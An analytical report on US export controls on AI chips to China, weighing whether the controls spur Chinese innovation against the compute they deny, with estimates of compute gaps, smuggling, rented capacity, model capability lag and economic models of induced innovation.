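# Do chip export controls help the rival they target? Weighing induced innovation against restricted access to compute

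## What do the chip controls restrict, and what side effect is in dispute?

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It has revised the rules several times, mostly to tighten them, but recently to loosen them for some chips. The controls aim to limit China's access to compute, the processing capacity used to build, train and run AI systems. Critics have said from the beginning that, as a side effect, the shortage gives Chinese firms more reason to invent ways to do without the best chips, and that those inventions may outlast the controls. Defenders answer that the inventions are worth much less than the lost compute, or that Chinese firms would have come up with them anyway.

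### What an AI chip does, and how to count it

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. To read or write one token (a word or a piece of a word), a computer multiplies its input by these numbers and adds up the results, which takes billions of operations. An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The chip also needs fast memory beside it, or it sits idle until the data arrives, and fast links to other chips, because developers train their largest models on thousands of chips working as one machine. Regulators have at different times set limits on arithmetic speed, memory speed and link speed.

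Engineers measure compute in operations, each a single multiplication or addition. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token, and training it takes about six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. The H100 and H200, chips from the American designer Nvidia, each have a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and reach perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would finish the training in about 17 days, while 1,000 would take nearly six months.

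Besides training models, developers use the same stock of chips to serve users and run experiments. If 100 million people each put 10,000 tokens a day through the model in the example, the service performs 2 × 10²³ operations a day, and in a month it uses as much compute as the training run did. Researchers also test new methods on small models before risking a large run, and many of these trials fail. A firm can therefore have enough chips to train one good model but too few to offer it widely or find out how to make the next one better. Research into doing more with fewer chips also requires chips, which is one reason to doubt that scarcity must speed it up.

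American regulators use their own measure of computing power, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20, a cut-down chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,400.

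### Finished chips and the machines that make them

The chip controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports. The rule restricts exports of finished chips above a set performance level and computers that contain them. It also restricts exports of equipment for making advanced chips, and the help that American citizens and companies give to advanced chip production in China. The bureau set a presumption of denial for most license applications, which means it will refuse them unless the exporter can justify an exception.

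Many of these chips are made outside the United States. The bureau controls them through its foreign direct product rules, which extend American jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign manufacturers make with American technology, software or tools. The rules can also apply when a Chinese company designs its own chip and orders it from a factory in, say, Taiwan.

A limit on finished chips immediately restricts what Chinese developers can buy, while a limit on equipment restricts what Chinese factories can produce some years later. The two controls also push the disputed side effect in opposite directions. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the criticism that met the first chip restrictions in September 2022. Critics argued that Chinese chip designers could not win customers at home because Nvidia and its American competitor AMD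 had better products, and that without customers they could not reach the scale they needed to catch up. On this view, the restrictions solved the problem by sending Chinese designers the revenue that had gone to American firms. This argument about the chip control is hard to fault, but it depends on somebody being able to manufacture the designs, which the equipment control is meant to make difficult.

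### The rules from 2022 to 2026

From 2018, the first Trump administration mainly restricted particular Chinese companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). It added firms such as the telecoms and electronics company Huawei to the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. The rule of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole and restricted chips based on their capabilities, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, cutting the speed of the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second.

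A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October and in force from 17 November. The rule simplified the performance test and extended the licence requirement to more countries, so that buyers could not easily route chips through them. The new test used total processing performance and performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area, and it covered the A800 and H800. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), published the same day, covered equipment. Nvidia then released the H20, which had much less processing power but had the fast memory that matters most when a model is serving users.

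The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), in force from 2 December 2024, then extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and to more manufacturing equipment. A companion rule added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the next administration never enforced.

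The Trump administration has since tightened the controls and then loosened them. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for export to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). Kurtenbach (2025) reports in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* that the government had promised by mid-July to grant the licences. In August the administration approved the sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

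Fortune (2025) reported that on 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received.

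Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China required Beijing's approval as well as an American licence. The first H200s reached China in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, with most of each buyer's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Shipments had stopped again by 17 November, when Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors of the halt, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in the quarter, and Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, noted that its forecast for the next quarter excluded Chinese data centres.

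The newest rule concerns chips that never enter China. Chinese companies could use cloud computing to rent processing power they were not allowed to import, which many American lawmakers regarded as a loophole, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was filed on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that the exporter knows will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, and linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*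 (2026), a law firm's guide. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also restricts chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What the government says the controls are for

US officials have given several different aims for the controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization", and also named nuclear weapons, intelligence and surveillance. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser had described a broader aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the old policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors, but that the United States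 now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced processors and memory. By December 2024 the Bureau had also made explicit the goal of countering China's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry. Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, paired that goal with delaying China's development of advanced AI.

A control can serve one of these aims and fail another. If the rules cut China's stock of advanced chips by two thirds, the American lead in AI would probably grow. But the Chinese military might be barely affected, because many weapons calculations need only a small part of the remaining chips and the state can give the military priority. If vetting instead let H200s through to retailers and video platforms but kept them from military suppliers, it would serve the military aim while adding to the compute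 Chinese labs use to try to catch up with American ones. According to the October 2022 rule, China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry makes end uses hard to tell apart, which is a reason to doubt that such vetting would work. The Bureau of Industry and Security invoked the American lead even when it loosened the controls in January 2026, citing the need to maintain "technological superiority".

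Whether the side effect helps the rival also depends in part on which of the government's goals is used to judge the controls. An independent Chinese chip industry would badly damage the military aim, because export licences can't restrict what an army buys from domestic factories. A better training method that Chinese researchers publish openly might leave the American lead about the same.

### Direct and second-order effects

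The direct effect of the controls is on China's access to compute and, through that, on its AI capability. A second-order innovation effect is any change the controls cause in how much, or in what direction, anyone innovates, including American companies, which lose sales that might have paid for research. Most of the argument is about three things that China may have gained.

The most commonly cited side effect is more research into efficiency. Developers who lack chips have a motive to raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of compute. The usual example is the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which used Nvidia's cut-down H800 chip. Another claimed gain for China is a domestic chip industry led by Huawei. According to an unnamed source in The Express Tribune (2025), American officials feared that a total ban would boost Huawei, and they saw the H200 decision as a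 compromise between a ban and selling Nvidia's newest chips.

The remaining claim concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company without enough chips to run its model for users worldwide can give the model away and let others supply the computing power. If developers elsewhere build on it, China gains influence over the tools they use. Kurtenbach reported a related warning from technology executives lobbying against the H20 restrictions, who said that controls could push other countries towards Chinese AI.

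### "After the controls" and "because of the controls"

Chinese firms have done all three things since October 2022, but that does not show that the controls caused them to. Measuring the controls' effect requires comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without them. If Chinese labs became four times as efficient in their use of compute over some period, but would have become three times as efficient without controls, the controls account for only a factor of 4/3. If the labs would otherwise have become five times as efficient, the controls slowed them down, even though their efficiency still rose fourfold.

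Other causes were at work over the same years. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and the boom that followed gave developers everywhere, whether or not they were short of chips, a reason to make models cheaper to train and run. According to the Congressional Research Service, Beijing had already adopted a plan in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, and it has tended to restrict foreign firms' access to its market as Chinese firms improve. A Chinese company that chose a domestic chip in 2026 may have been responding to US export licensing or to Chinese limits on imports. But if Beijing limits imports partly because it no longer trusts American supply, those limits are partly a second-order effect of the export controls.

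News reports seldom separate these causes. Chinese chip designers responded to the November 2026 rule by pointing to their domestic suppliers, and an unnamed analyst in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) thought that foreign restrictions could speed up Chinese chip manufacturing. But one of those designers, Biren Technology, said it had already replaced the affected components and services, so this rule cannot have caused that switch, though earlier rules may have.

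In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said Chinese leaders had sought an independent chip industry "for decades". It also cited substantial public evidence that China was responding to the equipment controls by funding its own toolmakers, supporting research and building additional facilities. The controls therefore probably changed what Beijing pays for, even though the ambition predates them. The spending alone does not show whether Chinese factories now make more or better chips than they would have made with unrestricted foreign machines.

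## Have the controls kept frontier compute out of China's reach?

Any benefit China gets from the controls has to be weighed against the compute it loses because of them. Frontier compute means the newest AI chips in the quantities that the most capable models need. The controls have not kept it entirely out of China's reach, because Chinese companies have smuggled some chips in and rented more abroad. But American companies still have about five to eight times as much compute, on most estimates. It is harder to say how much of that difference the controls caused, because Chinese companies also spend much less on chips.

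### Estimates of the compute gap

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. A plain count of chips can be misleading. Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, but most were cut-down models such as the H20. A million H20s amount to about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

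The broadest estimate comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, which combined customs records with figures for domestic production. It found that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate is based on where chips are located, not who uses them, so if Alibaba rents a data centre in Malaysia, the chips there count as Malaysian.

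Counts of working data centres give a similar ratio, but the evidence is thinner. *US vs China*, a private website, cites Epoch AI figures for March 2025 of about 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China. The underlying dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

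Other analysts have estimated how much compute Chinese companies can use, wherever the chips are located. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of some 20 million worldwide. A companion ChinaTalk analysis started from demand and calculated that Chinese companies would need at least 558,000 chips for the services they run and the models they train. Assuming that the whole stock works at 20% of its capacity, because many chips are in transit, in reserve or idle between runs, raises this figure to 2.8 million. The agreement between the two estimates provides only limited support, because assuming 40% would have given 1.4 million.

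The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total much higher, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, according to the South Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). That total does not necessarily mean China is catching up. The compute that chipmakers sell worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so China's stock has to grow very fast just to keep its share.

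Planned spending suggests the compute gap will widen. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors, plans to spend over $53 billion in three years. Alibaba may be exceeding that plan, since its capital spending reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier. These sums include buildings and power as well as chips, and a dollar buys less compute in China.

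### How much of the gap comes from the controls

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively concluded that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. It also cited public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025.

A buyer with a quarter of the budget who pays 1.6 times the price gets 1/(4 × 1.6), or about 1/6.4, of the compute, which is close to the sevenfold gap in Epoch AI's customs data. At American prices, the same budget would buy a quarter of the compute. By this rough estimate, the controls cut Chinese compute by a little over a third, and most of the gap would exist without them.

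That could easily understate the controls' effect. A price doesn't reflect the chips that a company cannot get at all. A company that cannot get chips will also have a smaller chip budget, less computing power to sell, and so less income to invest. But China's AI companies would probably be poorer than their American rivals even without the controls. The six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, and Brookings cites both limited capital and the export controls as reasons Chinese labs are short of compute.

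The extra cost also depends on what a company wants the chips for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington stopped sales in April 2025. That is roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent, while the H100s in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists had a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 each. Raw arithmetic for training models was therefore about three times as expensive on H20s as on the H100s that Chinese companies could not buy. The H20 was a much better deal for companies that wanted to serve users, because it has fast memory. The AI Futures Project's 60% averages over such different cases and uses figures from 2024 and 2025, before the United States restricted renting.

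### Leaks in the controls

Some Chinese companies bought large stocks of chips before the rules took effect. The AI Futures Project thinks DeepSeek's early success owed a good deal to such a purchase. Others bought the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay just inside the limits. Through these legal purchases, Chinese firms kept receiving useful American chips for years.

Smuggling has probably brought more compute into China than most early observers expected. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. One started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and press investigations, allegedly went missing or to China, and scaled that number up to account for undiscovered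 cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If only 10% does, smugglers have brought in more compute than China bought or made legally. Newer evidence suggests the trade is large but doesn't settle its size. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. By comparison, Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on about 0.17 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

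Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which was legal until the rule of November 2026 required licences for large customers. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) named Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among the companies training models in South-East Asia. Many customers signed contracts for five to seven years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought restricted technology through foreign cloud services. The Institute for Progress estimated that rented chips provide about 24% of Chinese AI companies' compute and smuggled chips another 22%, according to 정. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, who put the rented share at about 30%.

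If the Institute for Progress is right, smuggling and renting will raise Chinese companies' compute at the end of 2026 from about 2.5 million H100-equivalents to 4.6 million. The record since 2022 therefore shows what happens when Chinese companies can get around the controls. Chinese labs have kept fairly close to American ones under these conditions, but that doesn't show that strict controls would fail. The claim that strict controls would work is also untested, because nobody has tried them.

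The leaks also make it harder to judge how the controls affect innovation. A lab that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less reason to find ways of doing without them, so tighter controls might have led to more of the innovation that critics describe. They might also have led to less, because the lab would have had fewer chips to experiment on.

China's own policy has also kept some chips out. According to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite, Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong while urging Chinese firms to use domestic chips.

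### What Chinese companies said about shortages in 2026

Companies were already looking hard for foreign computing capacity before the November rule, and afterwards they complained about the rule openly. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China". He said training the next versions of Tencent's models would probably take longer, as ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres, according to Kok and colleagues.

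Smaller developers may have more to lose. 정, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses foreign compute. 정 also reports that Z.ai has had trouble developing GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. An analyst at the bank Maybank told Kok and colleagues that start-ups like Moonshot might have to rent compute from rivals, and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

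Most of these statements are forecasts made within days of a new rule. Executives have an incentive to prepare investors for bad news, and some may hope to influence licensing decisions. Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max model in the same week as its warning, so the shortage had not stopped its work. But the statements are good evidence that, four years after the first controls, large Chinese developers still depended on American chips for training and did not expect domestic ones to fill the gap quickly.

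Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese compute to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, with the rented part growing from about 1 million to 2.8 million. If the rule stopped all renting and every other source supplied as much as expected, the total at the end of 2027 would be 6 million. China's compute would still grow by about 30%, instead of 90%, while worldwide sales more than double each year. The other sources may also supply less than expected, since Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s and Washington plans to employ more export control officers abroad.

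### How evaluators measure capability lag

Capability lag is the time between the leading country's reaching some level of AI performance and the other country's reaching it. To measure it, evaluators first have to put very different models on one scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. Each model has a capability θ and each test question a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the question is

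σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a more capable one succeeds more often. A computer program then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the test results.

CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put the lag at about eight months because OpenAI had released GPT-5, the American model closest to DeepSeek V4, about that much earlier.

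This lag is backward-looking, meaning it measures the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag measures the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If both sides improve at steady rates, the backward-looking lag is the gap in points divided by the leader's rate, and the forward-looking lag is the gap divided by the follower's rate. For example, if the gap is 10 points, the leader gains 20 points a year and the follower gains 10, the backward-looking lag is six months and the forward-looking lag is a year.

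Most published estimates of the gap measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now, because estimating how long Chinese models will take to match the current American frontier requires a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives both figures. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier by the first measure. But on the trend at the time, a Chinese model would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months.

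The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into an index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

Several estimates of the gap from the summer of 2026 were shorter than the average. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed about as well overall as an American model from the previous December and matched one from February in cyber tasks. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. By autumn some estimates were longer again. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* on 12 November, put the American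 lead at six to nine months, and two weeks later Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

### Why the estimates disagree

The Stanford AI Index suggests a much smaller gap. According to *US vs China*, it put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in 2023. But the 2026 figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, while the 2023 figures come from MMLU and HumanEval, tests of general knowledge and programming. The drop therefore does not show how far the gap narrowed on any one test. The scores also do not show how long it would take to catch up, since 2.7 points could take many months to make up if models improve slowly on a test. Votes can also be nearly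 even when both models handle ordinary requests well, even if one is far better at difficult work.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, but eight months behind on CAISI's. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 because both solved nearly everything. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Keeping a test private prevents developers from training towards it, deliberately or otherwise, as they can with public tests.

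Kimi K3 provoked the sharpest disagreement. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its results in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the visible part of websites. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber tasks. scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on a popular index that gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems. These findings can all be true if Kimi K3 is much better at some tasks than at others.

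Lags based on public release dates also miss developers' access to their own models before release. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview in February 2026, about six weeks before its release. Estimates that combine many tests, some of them private, deserve the most weight. For Chinese models released in 2026, these estimates of the lag range from about four to eight months, which is close to the average since 2023.

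### Why a large compute gap goes with a modest lag

Compute sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, so a country that buys a seventh as much as the leader is buying the amount the leader bought about two years ago. Yet Chinese models are only about seven months behind.

One explanation is that no developer can use all of its country's chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled its chips in one project while American chips remained divided among companies, that project could compete with any single American company. Pooling might help China close the gap in future, but the division of chips among developers explains little about the past. DeepSeek had at most a fifth of OpenAI's compute, so the gap between individual developers was about as large as the gap between the two countries.

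A better explanation starts with the small share of a country's compute that a single training run needs. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could finish that training in 12 days, and China had well over a million H100-equivalents at the time. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, released three months earlier, is 16 times as high. The two models were only five points apart on Epoch AI's index, equal to about six months of progress at the pace American models kept between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

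Scarce compute also limits a follower less than it would limit a leader looking for new methods. The AI Futures Project points out that labs learn by reading one another's papers, hiring one another's researchers and using one another's models. A lab that knows an approach works can skip many of the leader's failed experiments, and some labs also train on the outputs of stronger models.

Serving users is different, because the compute it takes grows with every user and every request. In ChinaTalk's minimum estimate of 558,000 H100-equivalents, training and research account for about 128,000 and serving for the rest. A country with a fifth of the compute and an equally good model can serve a fifth as many people, or serve the same number with a fifth as much compute each. Lennart Heim made this argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to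 match American ones that year, but he saw an American advantage in total compute, which determines how widely a country can use AI. Epoch AI's index does not support his forecast that the models would match.

Comparing total computing speed may even understate this advantage. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its total computing speed grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that newer chips, which the United States still withholds from China, are better at running AI models than their speed indicates. However, Chinese models also run in data centres full of American chips, as *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes. A lack of chips at home therefore limits what Chinese firms can earn abroad more than how far their open-weight models spread.

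Training could become the tighter constraint if the largest runs keep growing. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than a hundred times the figure for Kimi K2 Thinking. Huawei's Horinger centre, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need about six months for a run of that size, even if its chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks the world's largest, could finish it in less than two weeks.

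## Why might losing access to chips make a rival innovate more, or less?

Chinese AI developers have fewer advanced chips than they want and pay more for the ones they get. Economists have argued for almost a century about how such shortages affect invention, usually with labour as the scarce input. A shortage can encourage or discourage invention, depending on how easily firms can replace the scarce input and on what they are trying to invent.

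### Prices and market size

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". He meant inventions that save whatever has become expensive. Economists now call this effect induced innovation. The spinning jenny, which saved labour in cotton spinning, spread quickly in eighteenth-century Britain but slowly in France and India. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2010) recounts the historian Robert Allen's explanation that British wages were high enough to make the machine worth buying.

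A higher price alone isn't enough for the same reasoning to apply to chips. Suppose the controls raise the price of compute by 60%, as the AI Futures Project estimated, and a lab with a fixed compute budget buys correspondingly less. A method that cuts the lab's compute needs by a tenth still saves a tenth of the same compute bill, because each unit of compute costs more but the method saves fewer units.

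*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) distinguishes two opposing effects of scarcity on research. The price effect draws research towards scarce inputs because they are expensive, while the market size effect draws it towards abundant inputs because an improvement earns more when people can apply it to more units. The elasticity of substitution between the inputs determines which effect is stronger.

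Let K be a country's compute and L everything else that goes into its AI systems, such as researchers' time. If K/L falls by 1%, the relative price of compute rises by about 1/σ per cent. The payoff to research that makes compute go further, relative to research that makes the other inputs go further, is then proportional to price times quantity:

(K/L)^(−1/σ) × (K/L) = (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ).

When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a shortage of compute leads to more research on how to save it. When σ is above 1, a shortage leads to less. For example, suppose K/L halves. With σ = 0.5, the relative price of compute quadruples and the payoff to this research doubles. With σ = 2, the price rises by only 41% and the payoff falls by 29%. Developers who can easily replace compute with researchers will use less compute, so they have less reason to study how to use it well. Estimates of σ for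 AI research fall on both sides of 1.

### More research, or only different research

This formula compares two directions of research. It does not show whether the total rises, and a lab could put a larger share of its effort into saving compute while inventing less overall. Acemoglu's 2010 paper deals with the total. Let Y be output and θ the level of technology. Scarcity of K encourages technological advances if

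∂²Y/∂K∂θ < 0,

and discourages them if the expression is positive. In words, scarcity helps if better technology makes an extra chip less valuable, and hurts if better technology makes an extra chip more valuable.

A chip shortage should encourage some of the innovations that people attribute to the controls and discourage others. As Huawei's chips improve, an extra Nvidia chip is worth less to a Chinese buyer, so a shortage of Nvidia chips should encourage work on Huawei's. A training method that helps only on very large clusters makes extra chips more valuable, so a shortage should discourage work on it.

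Algorithmic efficiency is harder to classify. A better algorithm gets more out of every chip, which makes chips more valuable, but it also makes effective compute more plentiful, which makes each unit of it less valuable. For a standard production function with a constant σ and constant returns to scale, Acemoglu's condition simplifies to

compute's share of total costs < 1 − σ.

If σ is 0.5, scarcity encourages efficiency research only while compute accounts for less than half of costs. If σ is 1 or more, it never does. This condition is stricter than the one for the direction of research because a developer with fewer chips produces less, so it gains less from any improvement.

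When σ is below 1, compute's share of costs rises as compute becomes scarcer, so the condition fails if the shortage is deep enough. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the other inputs are fixed at 1, output can be written as K/(1 + K), where K is compute. The gain from making algorithms 1% more efficient, and so the incentive to do it, is then proportional to K/(1 + K)². This rises from 0.16 to 0.25 when K is cut from 4 to 1, then falls back to 0.16 when K is cut to 1/4. If AI development works like this, mild controls could speed up efficiency research while severe ones slow it down.

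### Demand, practice and subsidies

The controls can also encourage innovation by sending some of Nvidia's and AMD's customers to Chinese chip designers, as the early critics in CSIS's account argued. Those designers then have a larger market, which gives them more reason to innovate (the market size effect).

More customers also give chipmakers more practice. Chipmakers find many faults only by manufacturing in volume, and software engineers find others when customers run real work on the chips. If unit costs fall by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, a firm that quadruples its cumulative output ends up with unit costs 36% lower. But a factory has to be able to make the extra chips, and the equipment controls make that harder.

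Governments may also respond to the threat. Bai, Jin and Lu observe in *Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy* that Chinese policies to boost demand, procurement and research in the restricted goods "soared" alongside American restrictions. Such responses are part of the case that controls can backfire. Blanding and Wen (2026) put the strong form of this case in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, arguing that restrictions can spur the breakthroughs they are meant to stop.

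All these incentives depend on how long firms expect the controls to last, because research pays off years later. In a model by Bai and colleagues, a country can reduce a rival's research by timing its export taxes so that the rival's prices are high now compared with later. Washington's reversals over the H20 and H200 may have had a similar effect. A Chinese designer has less reason to spend three years on a new chip if Nvidia might be selling in China again next year. Beijing can reduce that risk by restricting imports itself.

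### Experiments, foreign knowledge and duplicated work

Unlike labour in a cotton mill, chips are also an input to research. If a lab has enough compute for 100 trials of new methods and one in twenty works, it finds about five useful methods. With a third less compute, it can run 67 trials and finds about three. The lab can choose its trials more carefully or run them on smaller models, but some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. A shortage can therefore make researchers more motivated to find efficient methods but less able to do so.

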